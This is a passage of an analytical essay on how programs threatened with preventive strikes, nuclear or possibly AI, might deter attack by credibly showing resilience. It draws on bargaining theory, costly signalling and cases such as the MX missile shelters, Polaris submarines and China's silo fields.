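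If there is also a fifth site of the same size that the attacker can't find, the attacker can't destroy all five. On average, 0.8 known sites survive along with the hidden one, for a total of 1.8 out of five, or 36 percent.

Survival can be converted into delay by assuming that the surviving sites keep working and that, after R years, the owner replaces everything it lost. If a share s survives, the program loses (1 − s) × R years of full output, and this expected delay takes the place of p × D. The results below use a break-even delay of 3.5 years.

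| Time to rebuild | Expected delay, four known sites | Expected delay with a fifth, hidden site | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 6.4 years | 5.1 years | Yes, in both cases |
| 5 years | 4.0 years | 3.2 years | Only if there is no hidden site |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years | No, in either case |

The hidden site changes the attacker's decision only if rebuilding takes between about 4.4 and 5.5 years. Faster rebuilding has a larger effect in this example. Cutting the rebuilding time from five years to two reduces the expected delay by 60 percent, compared with 20 percent for the hidden site.

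These averages understate what the hidden site is worth to an owner who wants only one bomb. If the whole program could make the material for that bomb in six months, the hidden site alone could make it in two and a half years, so the strike would delay the first bomb by at most two years, even if the other four sites took eight years to rebuild.

### What the attacker believes

The attacker has to rely on its own estimates of these quantities. Suppose it doesn't know about the fifth site in the program that needs five years to rebuild. It expects a delay of 4.0 years and attacks, but the true expected delay is 3.2 years, too short to justify the raid. The hidden site limits the damage but doesn't deter the attack, and both governments would have been better off if the attacker had known about it.

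The attacker doesn't have to be certain that the fifth site exists. If it thinks the site exists with probability q, it expects a delay of 4 − 0.8q years, which falls below 3.5 once q exceeds about 0.62. An attacker that already thinks a hidden site is as likely as not would need only a little more evidence to reach that threshold, while one that has no such suspicion would need a lot.

The political scientist James Fearon developed a general theory of mistakes like this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why rational states fight when war harms both sides and they could agree to its likely result without fighting. He gave the example of two people dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If their chances are equal, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is sure of winning, each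 expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy both.

Fearon argued that fully rational leaders can disagree about their chances in a war only if they have different information. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so the other learns nothing from a claim that a weaker state could make just as easily. Telling the truth can also be dangerous if it reveals a state's plans. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan could have ruined it.

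The owner of a hidden site has the same problem as Japan. It wants the attacker to know that more than a third of the program would survive a raid, but the attacker expects a threatened government to say so whether or not it is true. Proving it by revealing the site's location would let the attacker bomb the site. A deep tunnel or a skilled workforce is safer to reveal. If the attacker believes the disclosure, it will correct the mistaken estimate that made the raid look worthwhile.

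The attacker may have secrets too. If it has a new bomb that can reach a tunnel the owner considers safe, revealing the tunnel will not deter an attack.

### When both sides agree and still fight

Fearon also showed that preventive war can happen when the two sides agree about their relative strength. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Let w₁ be the program owner's chance of winning a war today and w₂ its chance once the program has made it stronger. In Fearon's model, its rival attacks now if

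δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the rival's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much next year counts compared with this year. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the war would cost the rival as much as everything in dispute is worth for one year, so that c is 1. If the owner's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8, the left side is 0.22 and the right side 0.01, so the rival attacks. It would hold back if the owner's chance today were more than 0.71.

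Disclosing resilience can persuade the rival that w₁ is higher than it thought, but it does not lower w₂. Fearon's model also assumes that the winner of a war gets its way permanently. A raid on a centrifuge plant gains the attacker a few years at most, so his condition makes attacking look more attractive than the strike inequality does.

Secrecy can make a rival more willing to attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in its military power while a rival watches. If the rival sees the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of it. A secret reserve site lowers what an attacker can gain from a raid, but it also gives the attacker more reason to fear a surprise. Visible resilience creates a different difficulty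 for this model, because a rival can't stop the investment by threatening a strike that would plainly fail.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models when a rival will attack. The rival sees the program only imperfectly and waits until a bomb seems imminent before attacking, sometimes by mistake. Waiting makes sense only if a strike will still work later, so an owner may be especially likely to be attacked while it is building its protection.

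*Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence and puts more weight on the commitment problem. If the paper is right, rival AI powers could agree on exactly how much a strike would destroy and still have a reason to fight.

### Why an attacker might strike anyway

An attacker may value even a short delay very highly. Doubling v halves the break-even delay from 3.5 years to 1.75, which makes the program with five sites and a five-year rebuilding time worth attacking again. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examines all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack when they thought the owner might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and they would accept serious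 consequences to do so. The study also challenges the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation prevents such attacks. This weakens the case for relying on punishment to deter an attack, and a very high v weakens denial as well.

Overconfidence is harder to correct than ignorance. Fearon left irrational leaders out of his theory, but he quoted the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who blamed optimism before wars on "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". More facts may do little to change such a mood. Even careful analysis leaves a lot of room for optimism. When Raas and Long varied their assumptions about the bombs' accuracy, reliability and craters, the chance that a pair of bombs would get through at Natanz ranged from 12 to 70 percent, so a minister who wanted the raid could have chosen a favorable figure without making anything up.

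Some benefits of an attack don't depend on delay at all. The Iran Project's authors thought that American strikes could show determination, damage Iran's armed forces and discourage other countries from seeking nuclear weapons. A leader may also gain at home from a war whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens, a possibility that Fearon set aside. If B is the value of all such benefits, the attacker strikes when

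p × D × v + B > C

and if B is larger than C, it strikes even when it expects no delay. No proof of resilience can deter an attacker in this position.

The inequality also compares a strike only with doing nothing. *Analysis of National Strategies to Counter a Country's Nuclear Weapons Program* uses a broader model, with Iran as its example, to find the strategy with the lowest combined cost of carrying it out and living with its consequences. A government could still choose a strike that doesn't satisfy the inequality if it thinks every alternative is worse.

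### Striking again

An attacker can also strike again whenever the program recovers. If every raid does the attacker the same harm and causes the same delay, the option to repeat it doesn't change the decision, because if the first raid isn't worth making, the later ones aren't either. But later raids may do the attacker less harm, since the first may have destroyed the air defenses and already caused most of the diplomatic damage.

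For the program with four known sites and a two-year rebuilding time, each raid gains the attacker 1.6 years of delay. Suppose the downsides of the first raid offset 3.5 years of delay, and those of each later raid offset one year. One raid isn't worthwhile, and neither are four, which gain 6.4 years but have downsides equal to 6.5. Five raids are worthwhile, because they gain 8 years and have downsides equal to 7.5. An owner who proves that it can rebuild in two years might therefore deter an attacker planning a single raid, but not one prepared to carry out at least five.

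Strategists have seriously considered repeated attacks. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute argued that after an initial attack on Iran, further strikes and covert action might be necessary for months and years. The Iran Project estimated that making sure Iran never got a bomb would probably take several years of air and sea war, compared with several weeks for a four-year delay. Whether repeated sabotage would be viable against AI programs is still an open question, raised in the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

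Repeated strikes work only while the attacker can find what the owner rebuilds. Eisenstadt expected Iran to respond by hiding small plants in residential areas or industrial parks, or more likely by putting them deep underground. In the five-site example, even if an attacker destroyed the four known sites every time they recovered, the hidden site would still make as much material in ten years as the whole program could make in two.

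## Making resilience believed without giving away targets

The facts that would best prove a program's resilience are often the ones an attacker most needs. The location of a hidden site is the extreme case. Other kinds of protection are safer to reveal, but the details can still help an attacker. Revealing a tunnel's exact depth shows that current bombs can't reach it, but also helps an attacker work out how powerful a new bomb would have to be.

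The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long illustrate the difficulty in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but reveals this only after an American general has ordered an attack. Another general dismisses the news as a trick. Green and Long argue that a government with a secret capability has three unattractive choices. It can stay silent, which deters nobody; claim the capability without proof, which its rival will probably not believe; or demonstrate it, which may let the rival work out how to defeat it.

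### When states reveal a secret capability

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that revealing a capability can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, even when the capability depends on a weakness the enemy could fix if it knew. Scholars had mostly assumed that states hide such capabilities from their rivals. For example, a program that exploits a software flaw may become useless once the enemy fixes the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it. A hidden site is similarly fragile because it depends on the enemy not knowing where it is, while a deep tunnel can still protect what is inside after the enemy learns about it.

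Green and Long argue that two conditions make a state more willing to reveal a capability: the state could do the same job another way if it lost this one, and the adversary would struggle to counter the capability. The table gives their prediction for each combination of these conditions. The last column applies the theory to a program that fears attack, which Green and Long did not do.

| Does the state have a substitute? | Could the adversary counter it easily? | Prediction | Equivalent in a threatened program |
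|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Conceal | The location of the only reserve site |
| No | No | Mixed, depending on how long a countermeasure would take | The depth of a single, very deep tunnel |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed, depending on how well the substitutes would serve | The location of one of many small sites |
| Yes | No | Reveal | The skills of a large workforce |

For the first combination, Green and Long give the example of CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, known from East German intelligence sources. The United States had nothing else like it, and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so secrecy was the obvious choice. Their example of the last is from 1983, when the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that the Soviet government was lying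 about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and new codes and procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet air defense forces, a powerful bureaucracy that was likely to resist changing them.

The evidence for the theory is fairly thin. The 2020 article tests it on one extended case, the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines, which the United States kept secret in the 1960s and publicized in the 1980s. In between, a spy ring gave the secret away. Long said in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast interview, that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to include a state's ability to keep its secrets in the theory.

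A government that fears a raid has more reason to disclose than the theory implies. A state can still use a hidden weapon in a war, with the benefit of surprise, but a hidden reserve site helps only after the rest of the program is lost. The government would much rather prevent the raid, so it should be willing to risk some of the site's secrecy.

### Objections and additions

In *Article Review 145*, from the US Naval War College, Holmes (2020) objects that Green and Long confuse a capability with the equipment that provides it. The Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to complete a task, so a tank is equipment rather than a capability. A navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships several hundred miles away while hiding the technical details of the missile and its sensors. Similarly, the owner of a centrifuge plant could try to show that it can restart production within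 six months without revealing where it keeps the spare machines. Holmes concludes that a state can both reveal and conceal, although it still has to judge how much it can safely show.

Holmes also thinks that Green and Long understate how much secrecy reduces military effectiveness. Crews who can't practice with a weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a study for a Washington defense institute, gives the example of an early French machine gun. The army developed it in such secrecy in the 1860s that it never worked out how best to use it. The staff of a reserve plant that has never operated could also lack practice, so the plant's owner might overestimate how much of the program would survive a strike.

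Another difficulty is that observers judge by what they can see. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who noted that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennas crowded on deck, looked more formidable than American ships that kept better missiles inside the hull. Similarly, an empty tunnel with a massive steel door might impress a foreign minister more than a well-stocked warehouse, even if the warehouse did more to shorten the delay after a raid.

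David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long, warn that a rival that learns of a capability may copy it as well as counter it, and that other countries may do the same. Mahnken also lists fear of imitation as a reason for secrecy, and notes that the B-1 bomber, which the United States developed openly, influenced the design of a Soviet bomber. This risk matters less to a government that only wants to avoid a raid, because its tunnels are no easier to bomb if its rival digs tunnels too.

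### Showing that something exists without showing where

A government can reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States did this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. According to Mahnken, the secretary of defense announced the technology in August 1980, but the Pentagon did not unveil its first stealth fighter until November 1988, five years after the aircraft entered service. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long describe how American intelligence allegedly fed the Soviet Union misleading technical information during this period. In 1988 the CIA found that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat, but saw no evidence that they had a system to counter it. It's unclear how much the deception contributed to this. American intelligence had already estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable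 for at least a decade, partly because the Soviet Union developed new systems so slowly.

A threatened government could apply the same idea in several ways:

- It could build a short section of tunnel on a test range and let foreigners watch bombs fail to break it. This would show that the design is strong, though not that the real tunnels follow it.
- It could bring a few centrifuges to a neutral building and run them for visitors.
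- It could let its engineers assemble a machine from local parts in front of experts, which would show that they could replace lost machines.

Each demonstration shows a type of capability, so it need not reveal a location, but it may still reveal more than the owner intends. The bombing test, for example, would also give the attacker data for designing a better bomb. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, describes a similar risk with technology that a state uses throughout its economy and armed forces. Inspections of such technology, meant to prove that the state is keeping an agreement, may also expose other capabilities.

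Proving how many sites there are is much harder. Suppose an attacker thinks a program is equally likely to have one, two or three underground plants, and the owner invites foreign experts to visit one. If the owner would have been just as likely to invite them whether it had one plant, two or three, the visit shows only that at least one exists. The attacker should still consider all three numbers equally likely.

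If the plant comes as a surprise, the attacker also learns that its intelligence is worse than it thought. This makes further hidden plants more plausible, but does not show that any exist, let alone how many.

Showing visitors several sites in turn doesn't necessarily prove that several exist. Mahnken recounts that in 1955 the Soviet air force made its small fleet of Bison bombers look much larger when it flew them over a parade. An owner could similarly drive visitors in closed vehicles to the same underground hall three times. To count the halls, the visitors would need to mark each one so they could recognize it later, or have colleagues in all three at once. Mathematical methods can prove some facts about a computer file without disclosing it, but visitors to a tunnel need physical evidence.

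### Discounting what a bluffer could say

An attacker should ask how much more likely it would be to see a given piece of evidence if the reserve site existed than if it did not. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the site exists) / P(evidence if it does not).

A government without hidden sites is about as likely to boast of them as one that has them, so a boast alone should not change the attacker's estimate. It can even lower the estimate if governments with real reserves usually say nothing.

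Riskier behavior can be stronger evidence of a reserve. In the example of the program with four known sites and perhaps a fifth, suppose the attacker sees a 50 percent chance that the hidden site exists. The owner then lets foreign experts inspect one of the known sites closely, although this reveals the tunnel's layout. If 60 percent of owners with a reserve would take this risk, but only 20 percent of those without one would because they need every site they have, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1. The attacker now thinks the hidden site is 75 percent likely, which is above the 62 percent needed to deter the raid if rebuilding takes five years.

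The inference runs Green and Long's argument backward. If states tend to reveal what they can afford to lose, then revealing something suggests that they have a substitute. But a bluffer can use the same reasoning. If owners without a reserve start opening their tunnels just as often, the estimate falls back to 50 percent. The signal works only while bluffing is too expensive. Let b be what the owner gains from being believed, h the cost of the signal to an honest owner and f its cost to a bluffer. Honest owners will send the signal and bluffers will not if

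h < b < f.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the research institute CSIS, Jensen and colleagues (2024) describe two standard forms of costly signal. A leader can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, or a state can spend money on something expensive to reverse. They note that most research on such signals concerns a state's willingness to fight rather than its military strength. This limits how useful the research is to a threatened program. For example, an attacker who doubts that a hidden plant exists won't learn much from a leader's public promise to defend it.

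Spending money is more relevant, but it is evidence only of what the money bought. An expensive tunnel costs the same to dig whether or not the owner fills it with centrifuges, and the tunnels at Kumchang-ni turned out to be empty. An attacker should therefore ask which part that might be missing is the most expensive. For an enrichment plant this is probably the working machines, so evidence of steady output is more convincing than another tunnel entrance.

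Tests can mislead too. Mahnken describes the Homing Overlay Experiments of 1983 and 1984, in which the United States tried to hit a missile warhead with an interceptor. To deceive the Soviet Union, the organizers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but the first three interceptors missed by too much. The organizers dropped this plan for the fourth test and illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find. Officials reported a success. Soviet leaders took the wider American missile defense program seriously, but this doesn't show that the rigged test persuaded them.

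The Defense Department ended the deception partly because discovery would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technical superiority. A threatened government takes a similar risk when it bluffs, because an attacker that finds one fake plant may start to doubt the real ones. But Mahnken suggests that a state which has repeatedly hidden and then revealed real capabilities may gain a reputation for having more. Such a state could make a rival cautious without revealing its current reserves, although the rival couldn't estimate their size from that reputation.

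### Comparing the channels

Mahnken lists ways to reveal a capability, including speeches, parades, displays that satellites can photograph, arms shows and planted news stories. These methods differ in what an outsider can check and what they give away. The table compares them, along with expert visits and drills, for a program that wants to show it would survive a raid.

| Channel | What it can establish | What a bluffer could fake | What an attacker could learn |
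|---|---|---|---|
| Invited foreign experts | That equipment is real and local engineers understand it | The share of the program on show, or whether it normally runs | Layout, doors, power supply and often the location |
| Sites left visible to satellites | That digging or construction took place, and when | The contents | Exact coordinates and entrances |
| Parades and state photographs | The design and approximate size of machines | Working parts, numbers and dates | Technical details, and sometimes the location |
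| Tests and drills | That a design works, or how fast crews can restore output | The difficulty of the test | Procedures, transport routes and weak points |
| Leaks | Almost anything, if the rival thinks they are genuine | Whole documents | Whatever the leaked material contains |

Visiting experts can ask questions that the host didn't prepare for, as Hecker's party did at Yongbyon, but the host can refuse to answer or end the tour early. A rival may also distrust the experts, especially if the host chose them for their sympathies. Since visitors usually know where they have been, expert visits suit a site that the rival has already found or that the owner could do without.

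An attacker with satellites relies on its own images instead of the owner's word, but the owner can still arrange what the satellites photograph. China has built mock-ups of American bases in Japan on its missile ranges, which Mahnken counts as displays for satellites. The mock-ups suggest what China is practicing to hit without showing where it keeps the missiles. A threatened government could likewise rehearse repairing a damaged plant on open ground, far from its real plants. Digging at a real site would be more convincing evidence of protection, but would reveal the site's location.

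Parades and photographs reach many analysts at once, and the owner chooses the angle. But some of the objects shown may not work. China, for example, exhibited a mock-up of a combat drone at an arms show in 2018. Photographs can also reveal a location by accident, as North Korea's 2024 pictures probably did. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describes a race between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons and technologies that help others detect them. Analysts can apply new detection methods to old pictures, so a photograph that is safe when released may not stay safe.

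Drills are the most direct evidence of reconstitution. A government could shut down part of a plant, have its crews replace the machines and let outsiders time the work. This would also address Holmes's worry about equipment that nobody has practiced using. But the outsiders would need to choose which machines to remove, because otherwise the owner could prepare an easy repair. Even a fair drill would not prove that the crews could do the same after a raid had cut the power, blocked the roads and killed some of them.

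A leak can persuade a suspicious rival because the rival thinks the information's owner wanted to hide it. In 2015 Russian television showed a drawing of a nuclear torpedo, supposedly by accident. Long pointed out in the International Security interview that a state that knows a rival is in its computers can let the rival see part of a capability and also plant false information. The rival knows this and has to wonder whether any stolen file is genuine, so a planted leak is most useful when it points to something the rival can check independently.

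Mahnken proposes five questions for choosing what to reveal:

1. How much does the rival care about the capability?
2. How will its bureaucracy react?
3. How quickly can it respond?
4. How much effort will the response take?
5. How quickly can the revealing state make its next move?

The last adds to Green and Long's two conditions, because an owner who can dig a new tunnel faster than the attacker can develop a new bomb can risk showing the existing tunnel. But much of Mahnken's advice is meant to help the United States provoke rivals into wasting money, and even an obsolete or imaginary weapon may do that. A government trying to prevent a raid wants its rival to do nothing, and if it bluffs, a rival that sees through the bluff may attack.

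### Peacetime or crisis

Green and Long expect disclosure to be most useful in peacetime. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it may reveal a capability to prevent the war, but Long warned that the rival might back down, fix the weakness and return in two years. An attacker that called off a raid on a buried plant could similarly come back with a better bomb. Mahnken also favors peacetime, because crises are confusing and news of a capability is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for fighting.

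Jensen and colleagues are more optimistic about disclosure during a crisis. Their mathematical model has an aggressor and a defender that are unsure of each other's strength. It identifies three situations in which revealing a secret capability makes sense:

- *Substitution*: a much stronger state reveals a capability instead of making a more direct show of force.
- *Risk reduction*: a state reveals a capability to sober a rival of similar strength that is taking reckless gambles.
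- *Compensation*: a state reveals a capability because its forces have performed badly in another war and its rivals now think less of them.

The report illustrates these mainly with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea and with Russia's war in Ukraine, so they are better read as hypotheses than as findings about past crises. Substitution rarely suits a government that fears a raid, because such a government is usually the weaker side. Risk reduction assumes the two sides are roughly equal in strength, though its reasoning could apply to a reckless attacker of any size. Compensation may fit best. A government whose air defenses had just failed in a neighboring war could show that its most important plants did not depend on them.

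In the model, substitution requires the rival to notice the disclosure and revise its estimate. This takes time, because a satellite has to photograph the new tunnel and analysts have to interpret the image before anyone briefs the leader. A government that waits to reveal its resilience until the rival's aircraft are ready to take off may be too late. Jensen and colleagues also warn that officials seize on intelligence that supports what they already want. After seeing a photograph of a half-finished tunnel, one minister could conclude that a raid is becoming pointless and another that it has to happen this month.

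## Publicized survivability in nuclear forces

Nuclear powers have decades of experience persuading rivals that too many weapons would survive an attack. A *second-strike force*, nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate, deters by punishment, whereas a centrifuge plant that can survive a raid deters only because the raid would not delay the program for long. In both cases, the owner has to convince the attacker that enough would survive without revealing details that would help the attacker target it.

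### Having bombs and having bombs that survive

In the late 1950s, most Western writers on strategy thought hydrogen bombs had made a major war almost impossible because each side could destroy the other. In the RAND essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that these writers were confusing the bombs a country owns with the bombs it would still have after an attack.

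The journalist Richard Rovere thought that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. But that enemy could fire a thousand at each bomber. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were in extremely strong shelters at ten separate sites, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

Albert Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses, and destroy its targets even if they are sheltered. A weapon with an independent 80 percent chance at each of the last five would have only about one chance in three of clearing them all. Solving one problem can also worsen another. A submarine is hard to find but also hard to reach by radio, and its small missiles carry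 less to confuse the enemy's defenses.

Wohlstetter thought dispersal helped only up to a point. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a $16 million missile could destroy it on an unprotected base. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender was spending at least ten times as much as the attacker. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 comment on his essay, accepted that deterrence depends on what would be left and concluded that American strength had to be overwhelming, which would have been expensive at that ratio.

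If both sides' forces are vulnerable, Wohlstetter wrote, the situation resembles a gun duel in a Western, where each man can hope to live only by shooting first. Suppose two countries would both prefer peace. A country that strikes first loses a, and a country that waits and suffers the first blow loses b, which is larger. If it thinks the other will strike with probability q, waiting costs it q × b on average, so striking first looks better once

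q > a / b.

Let a be the harm a country would suffer if it struck first, and b the harm if the enemy did. If a first strike would almost disarm the enemy, a might be 10 and b 100, so a suspicion of just over 10 percent that the enemy will attack is enough to justify striking first. If the enemy could still retaliate heavily, a might be 90, and the country would wait unless it was nearly certain of an attack. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, so when both forces are vulnerable, a small suspicion can grow as each side reacts to the other's suspicion.

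Displaying a vulnerable weapon can be worse than displaying none. When Wohlstetter was writing, the United States was about to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, partly to show its allies that it was answering Soviet rockets. He pointed out that the missiles would be close to the Soviet Union and apparently lack bomb-resistant shelters, so they would be unlikely to survive a Soviet attack but could do great damage if used first. Soviet leaders might reasonably conclude that they were meant for a surprise attack. Wohlstetter thought such a force "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war".

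### Submarines with secret positions

The American missile submarine was the most successful answer to Wohlstetter's problem. The United States publicized the submarines but kept secret their patrol areas and details such as how much noise they made. In July 1960 the first of them, the USS *George Washington*, fired two Polaris missiles from underwater off Florida, and by 1967 the Navy had 41 submarines with 16 missiles each.

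A country can reveal more about its submarines than about a hidden bunker, because a submarine's position goes out of date within hours, while an attacker who learns a bunker's location can use it for years. The country can announce the size of its fleet, and even show visitors a submarine in port, without revealing where that submarine will be next month.

Two decades later, *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, still described submarines as highly survivable. It found no scientific basis for predicting a Soviet breakthrough in hunting them, but could not rule one out. It also warned that a method that worked against one kind of missile submarine might work against the others.

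At first, the Soviet Union had to send its missile submarines far into the oceans to get within range of their targets. Longer-range missiles let it keep them near home, where radio contact was simpler. USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part III*, an account on an American submarine museum's website, describes how land-based aircraft, other submarines and surface ships could defend them there. The Soviet Union gave up some concealment for this protection, since American planners now knew roughly where to look.

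### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

By the late 1970s, American officials feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy U.S. land-based missiles in their silos. In September 1979, President Carter announced a new basing system for the next missile, the ten-warhead MX. Bill Moyers Journal's *The MX Debate* replayed a clip of him calling the system "survivable" and "verifiable". These aims conflicted because the missiles had to be hidden to survive, but the Soviet Union had to be able to count them for verification.

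The Office of Technology Assessment describes an Air Force proposal to build 200 clusters of 23 concrete shelters, spaced about a mile apart, in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each cluster would hold one missile and 22 decoys, which a large truck would shuffle among the shelters. Earth barriers would stop the missile from moving to another cluster. The New York Review of Books described a version in which each shelter had four portholes in its roof. The Air Force could open them from time to time so that a Soviet satellite could see that only one shelter in the cluster held a missile. Presumably it would then have had to shuffle the missile and decoys again to hide the missile's location.

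The Soviet Union would have known the number of missiles and the position of every shelter. The only secret was which shelter in each cluster was occupied, in effect a list of 200 numbers from 1 to 23. A spy or new sensor that revealed the list could have made the shelters useless, so the decoys had to match the missiles in every way an outsider could detect. For example, they might contain metal to fool a magnetic sensor. OTA compared designing such decoys to developing a new technology and thought that some doubt might remain even after testing.

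The scheme also depended on having enough shelters. If M missiles hide among N shelters, and the attacker aims W warheads at different shelters, each with a chance p of destroying its target, the expected number of survivors is

M × (1 − pW / N), as long as W is no larger than N.

OTA assumed that p was 0.85 and that the United States wanted about 100 missiles to survive. The costs below, in 1980 dollars, are its estimates for building each system and running it for ten years. The number of survivors in the second row is based on the assumptions that the attacker sends its 2,400 spare warheads to shelters it has already targeted once, and that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

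| Soviet warheads aimed at the MX | Missiles and shelters | Expected survivors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 200 in 4,600 | 100 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 | 200 in 4,600 | 17 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 | 360 in 8,250 | 100 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,000 | 550 in 12,500 | 101 | $82.6 billion |

OTA thought the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads available for this attack by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995 if it kept building at the pace of the 1970s. The Air Force had planned for fewer. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, noted that the design was based on a Soviet force limited by an arms control treaty the United States had not ratified. Construction would also take so long that the United States would have to choose the number of shelters before it knew how many warheads the Soviet Union was building.

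A visible building program might itself have influenced that number. OTA suggested that slow construction could tempt the Soviet Union to stay ahead by adding warheads, while a large, fast program might persuade it that the race was pointless. In the second case, the program would have prevented the buildup that the extra shelters were meant to counter, but the United States would have learned this only after paying for them. The Soviet Union might also have spent its money protecting its own missiles, which the accurate MX threatened.

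The shelters were never built, so the plan was never tested. Reagan (1981) canceled them on 2 October, saying the Soviet Union could build missiles faster than the United States could build shelters, and just as cheaply. By OTA's figures, going from 4,600 shelters to 8,250 would have cost about $4.4 million for each additional Soviet warhead. Reagan told reporters that opposition in Utah and Nevada had not influenced him. He put the first MX missiles in existing silos, whose positions the Soviet Union already knew. He said strengthening the silos would help, but conceded that the protection would not be permanent.

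Deterrence may not have depended much on whether America's land-based missiles would survive. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), American bombers and submarines alone could have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy's value. Critics argued that only the land-based missiles could hit Soviet silos, and that without them a president could retaliate only against cities, but would hesitate because the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return.

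### China's silo fields

China has built something like the MX scheme without the portholes. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found three fields in the deserts of northern and western China with room for roughly 300 silos. China previously had about twenty. Inflatable domes covered the work at individual silos, but anyone with the images could see that the silos were laid out in a grid, about three kilometers apart.

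China let outsiders see how many silos it was building and where, but did not say how many would hold missiles. It may have wanted the fields to be seen, or it may have had no way to hide them. Either way, an attacker unsure which silos are empty has to aim at all of them, which would take 600 warheads at two per silo. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, had limited the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

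The drawback for China is that a cautious rival will also consider that every silo may be full. The MX scheme was meant to prevent such alarm by letting the Soviet Union count one missile per cluster. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to double its deployed arsenal within a few years, from about 350 warheads to 700, and cited a Defense Department projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. In October 2023, a commission appointed by Congress recommended that the United States prepare to put more warheads on its existing missiles. China's silos were only one reason for these worries, but they made a much larger arsenal more plausible.

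### Khrushchev's missile boasts

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to gain the benefits of a large missile force before he had one. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, he boasted that Soviet factories were producing large numbers of long-range missiles, but by 1961 the country had only a handful ready to fire.

Many Americans believed him. Kennedy warned in 1958 of a "missile-lag period" that would be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964 (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). He accepted that the United States would still have enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union, but he doubted that it could count on using them successfully, since it would not strike first.

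Kennedy became president in January 1961, and Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy secretary of defense, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March officials had concluded that the missile gap favored the United States. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara embarrassed the White House by mentioning this informally to reporters. By the fall, satellite photographs had made the evidence much stronger, and on 21 October Gilpatric announced the American lead in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia.

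Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts from Gilpatric's speech. Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many more medium ones, and that its second strike would be "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". He added that the government was making its forces harder to destroy through "hardening, concealment and mobility", and was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines. The speech disclosed the resilience of American forces as well as exposing a Soviet bluff. Gilpatric gave totals and kinds of protection, but did not give positions or explain how American intelligence had seen through the Soviet claims.

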